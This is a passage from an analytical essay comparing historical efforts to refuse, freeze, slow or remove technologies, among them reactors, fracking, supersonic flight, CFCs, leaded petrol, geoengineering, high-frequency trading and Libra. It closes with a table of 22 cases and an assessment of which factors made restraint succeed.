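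AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* attributes a tenfold rise in reactor construction costs to safety oversight. It adds that builders normally learn to make a thing more cheaply as they make more of it, but with few reactors under way they stopped learning, which kept costs high and discouraged further orders. A 2020 study by Philip Eash-Gates, Jessika Trancik and colleagues gives regulation a smaller share of the blame, as one of several causes along with falling productivity on building sites. On either account, opponents could block reactors without a majority in Congress by making each project slower and riskier than its investors would accept.

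Like Zwentendorf, the Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island was finished but never entered commercial service. Its owner spent more than $5 billion on the reactor, but the county refused to take part in an evacuation plan, and without a workable plan the plant had little hope of getting a full operating licence. The state took it over for one dollar under a 1989 agreement, and electricity customers paid most of the cost.

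Opponents had much less success against reactors that were already running. In 1980, Oregon's voters barred any new reactor until the country had a permanent site for nuclear waste and the state's voters had approved the plant. But they refused to close Trojan, the state's only reactor, in 1986, 1990 and 1992. Maine's voters also refused three times to close their state's reactor. Sacramento's voters did close a reactor in 1989, but their public utility owned it, and it had been out of order for much of its life. Trojan shut in January 1993, two months after the last vote, because its owner didn't want to pay for new steam generators.

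The stall in American reactor construction has started to ease. Two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia began operating in 2023 and 2024, after costing more than twice their original budget. In September 2026, regulators issued the first American construction permit for the BWRX-300, a small reactor.

### Fracking

*Hydraulic fracturing*, or fracking, releases oil and gas from dense rock by forcing in water, sand and chemicals at high pressure. France banned it in July 2011, before anyone was producing shale gas there, and cancelled three exploration permits. Companies challenged the law, but the Constitutional Council upheld it in 2013. French landowners had little reason to help the companies, because the state controls the rights to oil and gas underground. France could also keep importing gas, which later included gas from American shale.

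New York kept out large-scale fracking even though many landowners in the south of the state had signed leases and were waiting for royalties. The state began a review in 2008 and issued no permits while it lasted, which blocked large-scale fracking for six years without a ban. Governor Andrew Cuomo announced a ban in December 2014, citing unresolved health risks, and the legislature wrote it into law in 2020. Pennsylvania, which shares the gas-rich Marcellus Shale with New York, had an established industry with thousands of wells and never came close to a statewide ban.

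In November 2014, 59% of voters in Denton, Texas, chose to ban fracking in a city that already had more than 270 gas wells. An industry association and the state's land office sued the next morning. The following May, Texas took away cities' power to ban fracking, and Denton's council repealed the measure in June. Local voters were willing to give up fracking after it had arrived, but the industry had more influence over the state government, which could overrule them.

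Colorado's Proposition 112, on the ballot in November 2018, would have kept new wells at least 2,500 feet from homes, schools and water sources. State officials estimated that this would put about 85% of non-federal land off limits to new wells. The measure lost by 55% to 45% after its opponents, mainly oil and gas companies, spent about $40 million, many times what its supporters had. It was formally a freeze, since existing wells could have stayed. But output from a shale well usually falls by more than half in its first year or two, so a company that can't keep drilling soon has little left to sell. The theory predicted that some existing owners would support a freeze, but presumably they would do so only if their assets last, as taxi medallions and reactors do.

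Two years later, Colorado's regulators adopted a 2,000-foot limit, with exceptions, under a law the legislature passed in 2019. So supporters of the failed proposition got much of what they wanted without a public vote.

### Faster aircraft and slower cars

Two American policies restrained speed itself. One kept airliners from flying faster than they already did, and the other made drivers slow down.

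In the 1960s the US government agreed to pay most of the cost of developing a supersonic airliner. Boeing's design would have flown at about 1,800 miles per hour, roughly three times as fast as an ordinary jet, and airlines had reserved 122 of them. Critics objected to the expense and to the sonic boom that people along the flight path would hear. In March 1971 the Senate voted 51 to 46 against further funding, over President Nixon's objections, and thousands of people lost their jobs. Two years later the Federal Aviation Administration banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over American land.

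Foreign competition did not change the Senate's decision to stop funding an American supersonic airliner, although the Soviet Union and an Anglo-French partnership had both flown theirs before the vote. Only 14 Concordes ever entered airline service, and they burned so much fuel that few other airlines wanted them. American passengers continued to cross the country in five or six hours, as they had since the first jets.

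The overland rule stood for more than half a century. In January 2025 a start-up, Boom Supersonic, flew a test aircraft faster than sound without an audible boom reaching the ground. That June President Trump ordered the agency to replace the rule with a noise standard. By then the company had a possible way to avoid the harm, and it had orders from airlines.

The United States took only weeks to adopt the 55-mile-per-hour speed limit. Arab oil producers cut off supplies to the country in October 1973, and on 2 January 1974 Nixon signed a law that withheld highway money from any state with a higher limit. Many states had allowed 70. Drivers could see the reason in the queues at petrol stations, and the limit was supposed to be temporary. Road deaths then fell by about 16% in a year, partly because people drove less, and Congress made the limit permanent in January 1975.

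For years, most Americans told pollsters they supported the national 55 mph speed limit, and many of them broke it. A 300-mile drive took an hour and ten minutes longer at 55 than at 70. Montana, which previously had no daytime limit, fined daytime offenders five dollars. The National Research Council estimated in 1984 that the slower speeds were saving 2,000 to 4,000 lives a year. Congress nevertheless let states raise the limit to 65 on rural interstates in 1987, and abolished the national limit in 1995.

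The speed limit was adopted more quickly than the ban on supersonic flight, but it lasted less than half as long. This is partly because the ban was easier to enforce. It applied to a few airlines that couldn't hide a sonic boom, whereas the police couldn't stop every speeding driver. But drivers also noticed the lost time on every long trip, while passengers hardly thought about the two-hour flight to California that they never had.

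### How CFCs and leaded petrol went

*Chlorofluorocarbons* (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy ozone, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The United States banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978, which was relatively easy because other propellants were cheap and a pump could often be used instead. Refrigerators had no good alternative, and DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, cut back its search for one around 1980, when further regulation looked unlikely.

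In 1985 British scientists reported a seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required richer countries to freeze their use of CFCs, then cut it by a fifth, then by half. DuPont had by then resumed its research on substitutes, and in March 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs. CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue, and it could sell the replacements to the same customers. As substitutes improved, governments tightened the schedule. In 1990 they agreed to end production in richer countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. Developing countries got ten more years and a fund to help pay for the change. Makers of asthma inhalers got exemptions until they had a substitute that worked.

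The replacements were not ready when governments signed in 1987. The deadline helped produce them, because a company that developed one could now count on customers. Some of the first replacements also damaged ozone, though less, and others turned out to be strong greenhouse gases, so governments have since had to schedule their removal too.

Leaded petrol is evidence against the idea that early refusal is easier, because early attempts to ban it failed. American companies began selling petrol with a lead additive in 1923, to stop engines knocking. In October 1924 five workers at a New Jersey refinery died of lead poisoning. Several cities and states banned the fuel, and its makers suspended sales in May 1925. A committee appointed by the Surgeon General studied the question for seven months and found no good grounds for prohibition, although it warned that wider use might change that conclusion.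 Sales resumed in 1926. The industry was only three years old, but General Motors and Standard Oil owned it, and nobody had evidence that the fuel harmed the public.

Removing lead half a century later depended on the needs of carmakers, who fitted most 1975 models with catalytic converters to meet new pollution rules. Lead ruins these converters, so the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required larger petrol stations to sell unleaded fuel from July 1974. Owners of older cars could still buy leaded petrol, and they scrapped some of those cars each year. Surveys found that the lead in Americans' blood was falling along with the lead in their petrol. By 1985 the EPA could cut the permitted amount by about 90% within a year, and it let refineries ahead of schedule sell credits to those behind. A full ban for road vehicles followed in 1996. Algeria was the last country to stop selling leaded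 petrol for cars, in 2021. Many small aircraft still burn leaded fuel because no substitute suits all their engines.

### Dimming the sun

*Solar geoengineering* would cool the planet by reflecting slightly more sunlight back into space, most likely by spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts estimates the possible benefit at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and the cost at a thousandth of that. Nobody does it on any significant scale. The benefit would be spread across much of the world, and companies could charge for it only if governments agreed to pay, so until recently hardly anyone had a financial reason to push for it.

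Opponents have stopped even small solar geoengineering experiments. A Harvard team planned to fly a balloon over northern Sweden in 2021 to test its equipment, without releasing any particles. The Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people in the region, objected, and the flight never took place. Harvard ended the project in 2024. In June 2024, the city council of Alameda, California, stopped researchers from spraying sea salt from the deck of a retired aircraft carrier. AI Impacts points out that the reasoning in such cases is circular, since opponents argue that nobody has shown the technique to be safe and also oppose the research that could show it.

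Legislators have found solar geoengineering easy to ban. Mexico announced a prohibition in January 2023, after an American start-up released balloons of sulphur dioxide there. Tennessee passed a ban in 2024, and Florida and Louisiana followed in 2025. None of these places had a geoengineering industry to object. Some supporters of the bans believed that aircraft were already secretly spraying chemicals on them, so they thought they were stopping an existing practice.

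AI Impacts concluded in 2023 that opposition had prevented even research on cooling the planet, but that is no longer quite true. In May 2025 a British government agency announced about £57 million for such research, including several small outdoor experiments. That autumn Stardust, an American-Israeli company that hopes to sell cooling technology to governments, raised $60 million from investors.

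A government that used solar geoengineering heavily would find it unusually hard to stop. The sprayed particles fall out of the sky within a year or two, but the carbon dioxide whose warming they masked stays in the air for centuries. If a country sprayed for fifty years and then stopped suddenly, most of the masked warming would return within a decade or two, much faster than it would have arrived without the spraying.

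## Does finance refuse new products more easily than it slows old markets?

*High-frequency trading* is the use of computers to buy and sell shares and other securities within tiny fractions of a second. Like the supersonic airliner and the 55-mile-per-hour limit, it raises the question of whether to restrain speed itself. Nobody refused it before it arrived. American regulators have since had several chances to slow it down, but they have only allowed a few exchanges to slow their own trading.

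### A race worth two pounds

Suppose a dealer offers 1,000 shares at $50.00 on one exchange, and the price on a second exchange jumps to $50.05. The dealer tries to raise its offer, but information takes 185 to 341 microseconds (millionths of a second) to travel between exchanges' data centres in New Jersey, according to Rosenbaum (2026), in *Citadel Securities LLC versus U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission*, a federal appeals court ruling. A faster trader who saw the same public price buys the shares at $50.00 and sells them at $50.05, making $50 at the dealer's expense. This is called *latency arbitrage*. Dealers who expect such losses leave a wider gap between their buying and selling prices, so ordinary investors pay more to trade.

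The public gains very little from the race to trade first, since without it the old price would have lasted only a moment longer. But winning is worth a lot to the firms, so they have built microwave links between cities and rented space next to the exchanges' computers.

In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) blamed the arms race on exchanges handling orders one at a time, in order of arrival. They proposed *frequent batch auctions*, in which an exchange collects orders for perhaps a tenth of a second and then carries them all out at a single price. A trader who is five microseconds faster than the dealer would then benefit from that speed only if the news broke in the last five microseconds before an auction, or about one time in 20,000. If two fast traders tried to buy at the old $50.00 offer in the same auction, they would have to outbid each other,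 so the dealer would get close to $50.05.

Measuring the cost of the race required unusual data, because an exchange's ordinary records omit failed attempts to trade. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill's *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (2021) uses every message that traders sent to the London Stock Exchange about 350 companies' shares over nine weeks in 2015, including the failed attempts. Shares in each of the 100 largest companies had an average of 537 races a day. The winner typically beat the next trader by 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the message that arrived second won because of small random delays inside the exchange's computers.

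The average race was worth about £2, but races made up about a fifth of all trading. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the races cost other traders about 0.5 basis points, or 50 cents on a $10,000 trade, and that ending them would cut the cost of trading with dealers by 17%. If other stock exchanges resemble London's, the worldwide total would be about $5 billion a year. The researchers acknowledge that the move to electronic trading made trading much cheaper overall, and they object only to the races.

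Six firms won 82% of the races, while the cost was spread over millions of investors who would not notice losing 50 cents, which is the imbalance Olson described.

### An exchange that slowed itself down

IEX, a trading company made famous by Michael Lewis's 2014 book *Flash Boys*, sends every incoming order through a 38-mile coil of fibre-optic cable, a *speed bump* that adds a delay of 350 microseconds. IEX receives prices from other exchanges without that delay, so it can often update an old price before a fast trader's order gets through the coil.

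To become a full stock exchange, IEX needed permission from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American exchanges. The SEC received 474 comments, and IEX amended its application five times. IR Magazine's *IEX wins full exchange status* lists rival exchanges and Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, among the opponents. They argued that deliberate delays broke market rules and would make share prices less clear. The SEC (2016) approved IEX that June and required other trading venues to honour prices that could be reached only after a small delay.

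The SEC rejected a different design from Cboe, a larger exchange company. Cboe wanted to delay orders on its EDGA exchange by up to four milliseconds, about 11 times as long as IEX does, but only orders that would trade immediately against an existing offer. Dealers could have changed their prices without waiting. In its *Order Disapproving Proposed Rule Change to Introduce a Liquidity Provider Protection Delay* (2020), the SEC found that Cboe hadn't shown this unequal treatment to be fair. CFO's *Cboe Speed Bump Runs Into SEC Road Block* (2020) quotes the company as saying it was "extremely disappointed". The Chicago Stock Exchange had proposed a one-sided delay in 2016 and withdrawn it two years later.

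The SEC didn't reject plans for unequal treatment alone, though. Six months after rejecting Cboe's plan, it let IEX reprice publicly displayed orders when its software predicted that prices elsewhere were about to move. This also favours whoever posted the order. But the software was active for only 0.007% of the day, and 24% of IEX's trading happened in those moments, which was good evidence that fast traders were targeting them. Citadel sued over the decision and lost in 2022.

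In January 2025 IEX asked to bring the same approach to options, contracts to buy or sell a security at a set price. The SEC approved the request that September, and Citadel sued again. It argued that IEX would let dealers escape losing trades, and that brokers couldn't avoid IEX because market rules often require them to use the exchange showing the best price. The court rejected both arguments in May 2026. Judge Rosenbaum noted that an order doesn't reach IEX until it leaves the cable, so no dealer backs out of a trade already agreed. IEX Options opened on 2 October 2026, according to OCC (2026), the clearing house that settles its trades.

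IEX took 21 months to get one new options exchange with a delay of about a third of a millisecond. After ten years, its stock exchange handles a little over 4% of American share trading.

### Why the rest of the market stayed fast

The SEC has never required batch auctions or a market-wide delay. In 2014 its chair, Mary Jo White, said she was "personally wary of prescriptive regulation that attempts to identify an optimal trading speed", though she was open to exchanges trying batch auctions themselves. A delay on one exchange lets fast traders keep racing on the others. The exchange also starts the process by applying to the SEC, which must approve the delay if it meets the legal standard, whereas a market-wide rule would need the SEC to act first, against the wishes of most of the industry.

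No large exchange has adopted batch auctions, even though investors would prefer to trade where nobody can pick off old prices. *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* (Budish, Lee and Shim, 2024) attributes this to how exchanges make money. American exchanges compete so hard for trades that they charge an average of about a hundredth of a cent per share. They make much more by selling speed, in the form of fast data feeds and space for traders' computers. The three main exchange groups earned $675 million to $790 million from this in 2015, and perhaps $1.3 billion to $1.5 billion by 2022.

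In Budish, Lee and Shim's model, the first exchange to switch would win customers and could charge them more. But rivals could then copy it, competition would push fees back down, and every exchange would have lost its income from speed. So the established exchanges all prefer not to switch. IEX was a newcomer with no such income to protect. Budish, Lee and Shim think a modest push might be enough to get an exchange to switch, such as a period in which rivals could not copy the first one to do so.

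The same rule would have been far easier on traders if it had come earlier. When people still shouted orders across a trading floor, an auction every tenth of a second would have slowed nobody down, but nobody had a reason to propose one. By 2015, the rule would have made the fastest firms' equipment nearly worthless. Taiwan's stock exchange held auctions every few seconds, left over from an older system, until it switched to continuous trading in March 2020.

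American rules may now be moving further from mandating a delay. Law360's *SEC Proposes Rescinding Trade-Through Rule* describes a June 2026 SEC proposal to let exchanges carry out share trades at worse prices than those displayed elsewhere. Traders would then be freer to ignore IEX's stock exchange, so its delay would become more fully optional. *SEC Eyes Sweeping Market Reforms* (Lyudvig, 2026) reports that wider changes to market rules could follow in early 2027.

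### Sweden's transaction tax

Sweden slowed its whole stock market with a tax, and passing the law was the easy part. From January 1984, the buyer and seller of a share each paid 0.5%. The government wanted money to reduce its deficit. According to Barr and Sellin's *Throwing sand in the gears*, trade unions also resented how much the financial industry paid people for work the unions considered unproductive. Parliament approved the tax over the objections of business and the Finance Ministry. In July 1986 it doubled the rate, bringing the total tax on a trade to 2%.

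The tax applied to trades that went through a Swedish broker, so foreign investors could avoid it by using a broker elsewhere. In *International Experiences with Securities Transaction Taxes* (1994), Campbell and Froot found that by 1989 only 23% of trading in Ericsson, the most actively traded Swedish company, took place in Stockholm. Much of the rest had gone to London. A group of large American investors paid 68% of the full tax on their Swedish trades in 1987 but only 13% in 1990, although the rate hadn't changed. Swedish investors found it harder to leave, partly because the government charged them for moving money abroad, and many simply traded less.

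In January 1989 the government extended the tax to bonds and other debt. The top rate was only 0.015% for each side of a trade, but debt traders work with very small margins. Turnover in the money market, where banks and governments borrow for short periods, fell from about 1,750 billion kronor in 1988 to 532 billion in 1989, and trading in interest-rate options disappeared. The government bore some of the tax itself through higher borrowing costs.

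Revenue was disappointing, and Umlauf (1993) found in *Transaction Taxes and the Behavior of the Swedish Stock-Market* that volatility did not decline after the tax took effect. Parliament ended the tax on debt after 15 months, halved the tax on shares in January 1991 and abolished it that December. Only some of the trading returned to Stockholm. The city's share of trading in Ericsson had recovered to 41% by 1992, but its average share for large Swedish companies rose only from 52% to 56%.

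Two other taxes suggest that Sweden's failed more because traders could escape it than because it was a slowdown. Sweden had earlier taxed share purchases at 0.3%, from 1908 until 1979, partly to discourage speculation, and for most of that time investors couldn't easily trade abroad. Britain charges 0.5% when ownership of a British company's shares changes, wherever the trade takes place. The rate has stayed the same since 1986, though in November 2025 the government exempted newly listed companies for three years.

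### Halting a crash

*Circuit breakers* slow trading far more than a tax does, because they stop it. On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell 22.6%. A year later, American exchanges agreed to suspend trading whenever prices fell by a set amount. Today, trading in American shares stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7%, and again if it falls 13%. A 20% fall ends trading for the day.

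The exchanges accepted this much more readily than they would accept batch auctions. The crash had frightened everyone, including the firms that would have to stop trading. A halt also applies to all traders at once, so none falls behind its rivals, and it costs the exchanges almost nothing in a normal year. They stopped the whole market under these rules once in October 1997, and then four times in March 2020 as the Covid-19 pandemic spread.

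China's circuit breaker lasted four days. Starting on 4 January 2016, its exchanges paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed for the day after a 7% fall. Falling prices closed the market that day and again on 7 January, after less than half an hour of trading. Many investors had apparently rushed to sell before the next halt could trap them. Regulators suspended the system that evening. A brief halt is therefore easy to keep only if traders expect it to be rare.

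### Libra

In June 2019 Facebook and 27 partner organisations announced Libra, a planned digital currency backed by a reserve of ordinary currencies and government debt. People would send it through apps such as WhatsApp. Facebook already had more than two billion users, and governments worried that a private currency could spread across the world before they had decided how to regulate it.

Politicians reacted within hours. In July leading Democrats in the House of Representatives asked Facebook to stop work on the project, and in September the French and German governments said they opposed it. In October two senators warned Visa, Mastercard and the payments company Stripe that joining could bring closer scrutiny of their other business. All three left within days. The remaining partners replaced the basket of currencies with coins each tied to a single currency, renamed the project Diem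 and found an American bank to issue the coins. In January 2022 they sold the technology to that bank for about $200 million, saying federal regulators had made clear the project couldn't go ahead.

No legislature had to ban Libra, because its partners needed regulators' approval, or at least a bank that wasn't afraid of its regulators. As predicted, the need for prior approval made Libra easier to refuse, even though one of the richest companies in the world was behind it. Refusal was also easier because Libra had no users yet, Facebook's income came from advertising, and commercial banks had their own reasons to oppose the project.

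Other companies went on selling a very similar product. *Stablecoins* are digital tokens whose issuers promise to keep them at a fixed value, usually one dollar. The largest, Tether, dated from 2014, and its early users were mainly cryptocurrency traders. The total value of stablecoins grew from less than $10 billion in 2019 to about $250 billion by mid-2025. That July President Trump signed the GENIUS Act, which allows companies to issue stablecoins under federal rules. The Senate had passed it 68 to 30 and the House 308 to 122.

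So the refusal stopped Facebook, but stablecoins became legal and their market grew much larger. Tether grew gradually while few politicians were watching, and by 2025 the industry had users, lobbyists and large holdings of American government debt. The law still reflects some of the fear of Facebook. A public company whose main business isn't finance can issue a stablecoin only if three senior officials unanimously approve. The law also forbids issuers from paying interest, which protects banks from losing deposits to them.

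### The digital dollar

A *central bank digital currency* is electronic money that a central bank issues. The public could hold a retail version directly, much as they hold banknotes. On 23 January 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies not to establish, issue or promote one. In July the House voted by 219 to 210 to put a ban into law. An executive order is easy to issue, but without a law behind it the next president can cancel it just as easily.

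The refusal of a digital dollar is weak evidence that refusing is easy, because hardly anyone with money at stake wanted one. Opponents said that it would let the government watch what people bought, and banks feared that customers would move their deposits to the central bank. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, had already said that it wouldn't issue a digital dollar without authority from Congress. China has tested a digital currency since 2020, but most Chinese shoppers were already happy with their payment apps, so Americans have had no great success abroad to envy. They also have dollar stablecoins, which serve many of the same purposes.

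### Onions and box-office takings

A *futures contract* is an agreement to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. In 1955 onion futures made up about a fifth of trading on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. That autumn two traders, Vincent Kosuga and Sam Siegel, bought nearly all the onions in Chicago. They then bet that the price would fall and flooded the market. By March 1956 a 50-pound bag of onions sold for 10 cents, less than the empty bag had cost, and some growers went bankrupt.

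Growers asked Congress to ban onion futures, and Gerald Ford, then a congressman from Michigan, sponsored the bill. The exchange fought the bill and then challenged the law in court, but lost both times. The ban took effect in 1958 and still stands. Congress did not compensate the exchange, but the harm was easy to see, and growers could still agree on prices directly with buyers. The exchange soon introduced futures in pork bellies and cattle, and later in currencies, and became one of the largest in the world, so it had little reason to spend money on restoring onion futures.

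In 2010 Congress added box-office futures to the ban on onion futures. Two companies had won approval that June to trade futures on films' box-office takings, which would have let investors bet that a film would flop. Hollywood studios objected, and the ban became law in July as a small part of the Dodd-Frank Act, a package of reforms passed after the financial crisis. No market in the contracts had developed by then. Banning box-office futures took a few months, compared with more than two years from the crash in onion prices to the ban on onion futures. However, the studios were much better organised than the onion growers, and a large bill that could include the ban was already going through Congress.

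## What do the cases show together?

The two futures bans fit the idea that refusing something is easier than removing it, but other cases fit less well. The table covers 22 attempts at restraint, including some that failed. The one new case is human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to find out quickly whether a vaccine works.

| Case | Kind | Value given up | Organised users | Visible harm | Substitute | Rivals | Outcome and duration |
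|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen bomb, 1949 | Refusal | High | None | No | Atomic bombs | Strong | Not adopted |
| MIRVs, 1969 | Refusal | High | Armed forces, preparing | No | Single warheads | Strong | Not adopted |
| US supersonic airliner, 1971 | Refusal | Moderate | None, but eager airlines | Sonic booms | Ordinary jets | Some | Funding ended; overland ban stood over 50 years |
| Some gene splicing, 1974 | Refusal | Moderate | A few laboratories | No | Safer experiments | Some | Held for 7 months, then guidelines |
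| Austrian nuclear power, 1978 | Refusal | Moderate | Utilities, no customers | No | Other power plants | Weak | In force after 48 years |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Refusal | Low | None | No | Dazzlers | Weak | In force after 31 years |
| Edited embryos, 1997 | Refusal | Low | None | No | Embryo testing | Weak | In force after 29 years, with one famous breach |
| Libra, 2019 | Refusal | Moderate | None | No | Other digital payments | Weak | Abandoned in 2022; similar coins legal by 2025 |
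| Covid-19 challenge trials, 2020 | Refusal | High, if they had worked | None | No | Ordinary trials | Weak | Held for about a year |
| Spread of nuclear weapons, 1968 | Freeze | High for some | Existing owners, in favour | Hiroshima | Allies' protection | Strong | Nine owners after 58 years |
| Modified crops in Europe, 1999 | Freeze | Moderate | Seed companies | No | Ordinary crops | Some | Ended after 5 years; little planting since |
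| New Swiss reactors, 2017 | Freeze | Low | Power companies | Fukushima | Renewables | Weak | Parliament voted to lift it after 9 years |
| New Colorado wells, 2018 | Freeze | High | Oil and gas companies | Local | Few | Weak | Not adopted; similar rule 2 years later |
| 55 mph limit, 1974 | Slowdown | Moderate | Drivers, loosely | Fuel shortage | None | None | Loosened after 13 years, abolished after 21 |
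| Swedish trading tax, 1984 | Slowdown | Moderate | Banks and brokers | No | Trading abroad | Strong | Abolished after 8 years |
| Batch auctions, 2015 | Slowdown | High for a few firms | Fast traders, exchanges | Hardly any | None | Strong | Not adopted |
| Leaded petrol, 1925 | Removal | High | General Motors, Standard Oil | Five deaths | Disputed | None | Not adopted |
| Leaded petrol, 1974 | Removal | Low | Refiners | Air pollution | Unleaded petrol | None | Complete for road vehicles after 22 years |
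| CFCs, 1987 | Removal | Moderate | Chemical companies | Ozone hole | In development | Weak | Mostly complete in richer countries after 9 years |
| Landmines, 1997 | Removal | Low, later high near Russia | Armies | Maimed civilians | Partial | Some, later strong | Five states left after 28 years |
| German reactors, 2000 | Removal | High | Utilities | Chernobyl, then Fukushima | Coal, renewables | Weak | Complete after 23 years |
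| Swiss reactors, 2016 | Removal | High | Utilities | Fukushima | Imports, renewables | Weak | Not adopted |

The ratings for value and rivals are rough judgements made in hindsight. The cases aren't a random sample. They are well documented and mostly American or European. Some were chosen because they form a pair, like the two Swiss votes, and others because they looked likely to contradict the theory, like the hydrogen bomb. A random sample would require a list of every technology that anyone has seriously tried to restrain, which nobody has.

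### Do refusals pass more often, cost less or last longer?

People who call refusal easier could mean any of these, and the evidence differs for each.

We can't tell from the table whether refusals go ahead more often than slowdowns and removals, because the answer depends on how one case is labelled. Seven of the nine refusals went ahead, compared with six of the nine slowdowns and removals. Leaded petrol had been on sale for two years when cities and states tried to ban it in 1925, so we count that attempt as a removal. But the industry was so young that one could call it a late refusal. In that case, seven of ten refusals went ahead, compared with six of eight slowdowns and removals, so slowdowns and removals would have the higher rate.

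There is better evidence that refusals take less political effort. Germany compensated its utilities, the CFC treaty came with a fund for developing countries, and American refiners had two decades to remove lead from petrol. Most of the refusals needed no comparable concessions, though Austria's utilities lost a finished reactor. In the Swiss double ballots, the cleanest measure of the difference, the milder nuclear proposal led by 7 or 8 percentage points. The ballots compared a freeze with a removal, so they provide little evidence about outright refusal, but they suggest that the advantage is real and fairly small.

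Charlie Harrison estimated how much protests raised the chance of each restraint, and the estimates give no reason to think that early protest always works better. The highest range, 40 to 70 percentage points, was for cuts to Britain's emissions, which came from long-established uses of fossil fuels. One of the lowest, 1 to 15, was for Sweden's decision not to build nuclear weapons. Other cases do fit the idea that campaigners achieve more early on. The range was 30 to 60 for the cancelled Harvard geoengineering flight and 30 to 50 for Europe's stop on genetically modified crops, but only 10 to 30 for the German nuclear phase-out. These numbers are informed guesses. Harrison spent only a few hours on each case, chose cases that had ended in at least some restraint, and had joined protests against AI.

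Refusals tend to last, but so do some removals. Austria has gone 48 years without nuclear power, and leaded petrol and CFCs show no sign of returning. The slowdowns were the least durable, with the Swedish tax lasting eight years and the national speed limit 21. Two cases can't prove much, but they fit the theory of adaptation, since a slowdown gives people less reason to switch to an alternative than a removal does.

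Arms control offers a rough check. Scharre and Lamberth list four bans on placing weapons somewhere new (Antarctica, the moon, the seabed and, for weapons of mass destruction, space) and rate all four as successful. They also list three agreements that limited the size of existing forces. They rate the limits on nuclear weapons and launchers as successful, those on navies between the world wars as short-lived, and those on conventional forces in Europe as having collapsed. But they add that bans on placing weapons somewhere new have worked only where weapons there had little military value, so timing may not explain their success.

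In 2023 Zach Freitas-Groff studied how long policies last when American states decide them by narrow referendum votes. According to *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, he found that the chance of such a policy still being in force fell to about 40% over a few decades, then stayed near that level even a century later. Austria decided on its reactor by one percentage point. Its ban has outlasted many policies decided by close votes, but its survival isn't astonishing when about 40% of such policies last.

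Some refusals rest on custom among a small group and can weaken fast. Climate scientists largely avoided geoengineering until 2006, when the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo. AI Impacts reports that the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold over the next two years.

### How the predictions fared

As predicted, refusal was easier when a technology needed prior approval. Regulators could block Libra, embryo editing, modified crops and challenge trials by withholding permission. AI Impacts suggests that this is partly because regulators are blamed when something they approve goes badly but get little credit when it goes well, and few people blame them for rejecting something good. This would add to people's general preference for inaction. But the power to withhold permission didn't always lead to refusal, since Truman could have withheld it for the hydrogen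 bomb and chose not to.

The successful removals all followed visible harm, and most came with a substitute or compensation for those who lost out. But the two failed removals also followed visible harm. Refinery workers had died in 1924, and Swiss voters had seen Fukushima. Visible harm may be necessary for a removal, but it isn't sufficient. The Swedish tax passed without visible harm or compensation. Traders could trade in London instead, which made the tax easier to bear but also caused it to fail.

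Swiss voters supported freezes more than removals when they could compare them directly, and states with nuclear weapons supported a freeze that protected their position. Colorado's drillers opposed a freeze because their wells' output declines quickly.

The prediction about industry was less accurate. Boeing, Facebook and Europe's seed companies were rich and organised, but they all lost. They lacked customers who would miss the product. Investors alone seem to protect a technology less well than Olson's and Tullock's arguments imply, at least when a government has to fund or approve it.

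The presence of a strong rival mattered more. Both refusals that failed, of the hydrogen bomb and MIRVs, faced one. None of the seven refusals that succeeded did, unless one counts Concorde, which was only a commercial threat to Boeing. The cases give little support to the prediction that removals are most vulnerable at first. Countries withdrew from the treaties on intermediate-range missiles and landmines after about three decades, when old threats returned.

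Some freezes protect established companies. Banks opposed Libra, and gene-therapy companies oppose edited babies. Refusing a technology may therefore look easier than reversing one partly because it is easier to keep newcomers out. This advantage would disappear if the restraint applied to the established companies themselves.

### Missing cases

Refusals that never became controversial leave few records. Maas, a researcher on AI governance, has collected about 160 candidate cases of technologies that people delayed, restrained or abandoned, though many still need proper study. He notes in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that many people had thought these technologies, which include nuclear-powered aircraft and a Soviet computer network, were inevitable. If quiet refusals are common, a table of famous disputes makes refusal look rarer and harder than it is.

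But failed refusals are overlooked too, because once a technology is everywhere, few people remember that anyone tried to stop it. Hardly anyone who shops online today would think of encryption as a technology the US government tried and failed to hold back. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, describes how the US National Security Agency (NSA) tried in the 1970s to stop another government agency from funding academic research on encryption. That failed, as did an attempt to use arms-export rules against a scientific conference. In 1979 the NSA began talking to the researchers openly, and for a time both sides accepted some security review. Export limits on strong encryption lasted about two more decades. By then banks, shops and hospitals needed secure connections, and in 1996 the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, concluded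 that wider use would do more good than harm. The limits were mostly gone within a few years.

These two gaps in the record distort the apparent success rate of refusal in opposite directions, and nobody knows which gap is larger. As an invented example, suppose 40 refusals were attempted and half succeeded. Refusal would seem to work a third of the time if historians remembered 5 of the successes and 10 of the failures, and two thirds of the time if they remembered 10 successes and 5 failures.

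Ambitious proposals can attract attention and later be forgotten. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that a disruptive technology can briefly make sweeping rules look possible, although most proposals for them fail. It cites the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy.

### Were the refused technologies worth having?

As with the weapons bans, some refusals elsewhere may have been easy because the technology wasn't very useful. Maas's list, for example, includes early electric cars, which he says lost ground partly because buyers thought petrol cars more masculine. But buyers also had a practical reason to choose petrol, since batteries remained far behind petrol engines for most of the following century.

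AI Impacts tried to deal with this by looking only for technologies that someone had a strong reason to want. As AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* explains, a case counts if somebody could have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but held back because of harm that would fall on others. The researchers found candidates by brainstorming, asking people and reading. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three that they investigated in detail:

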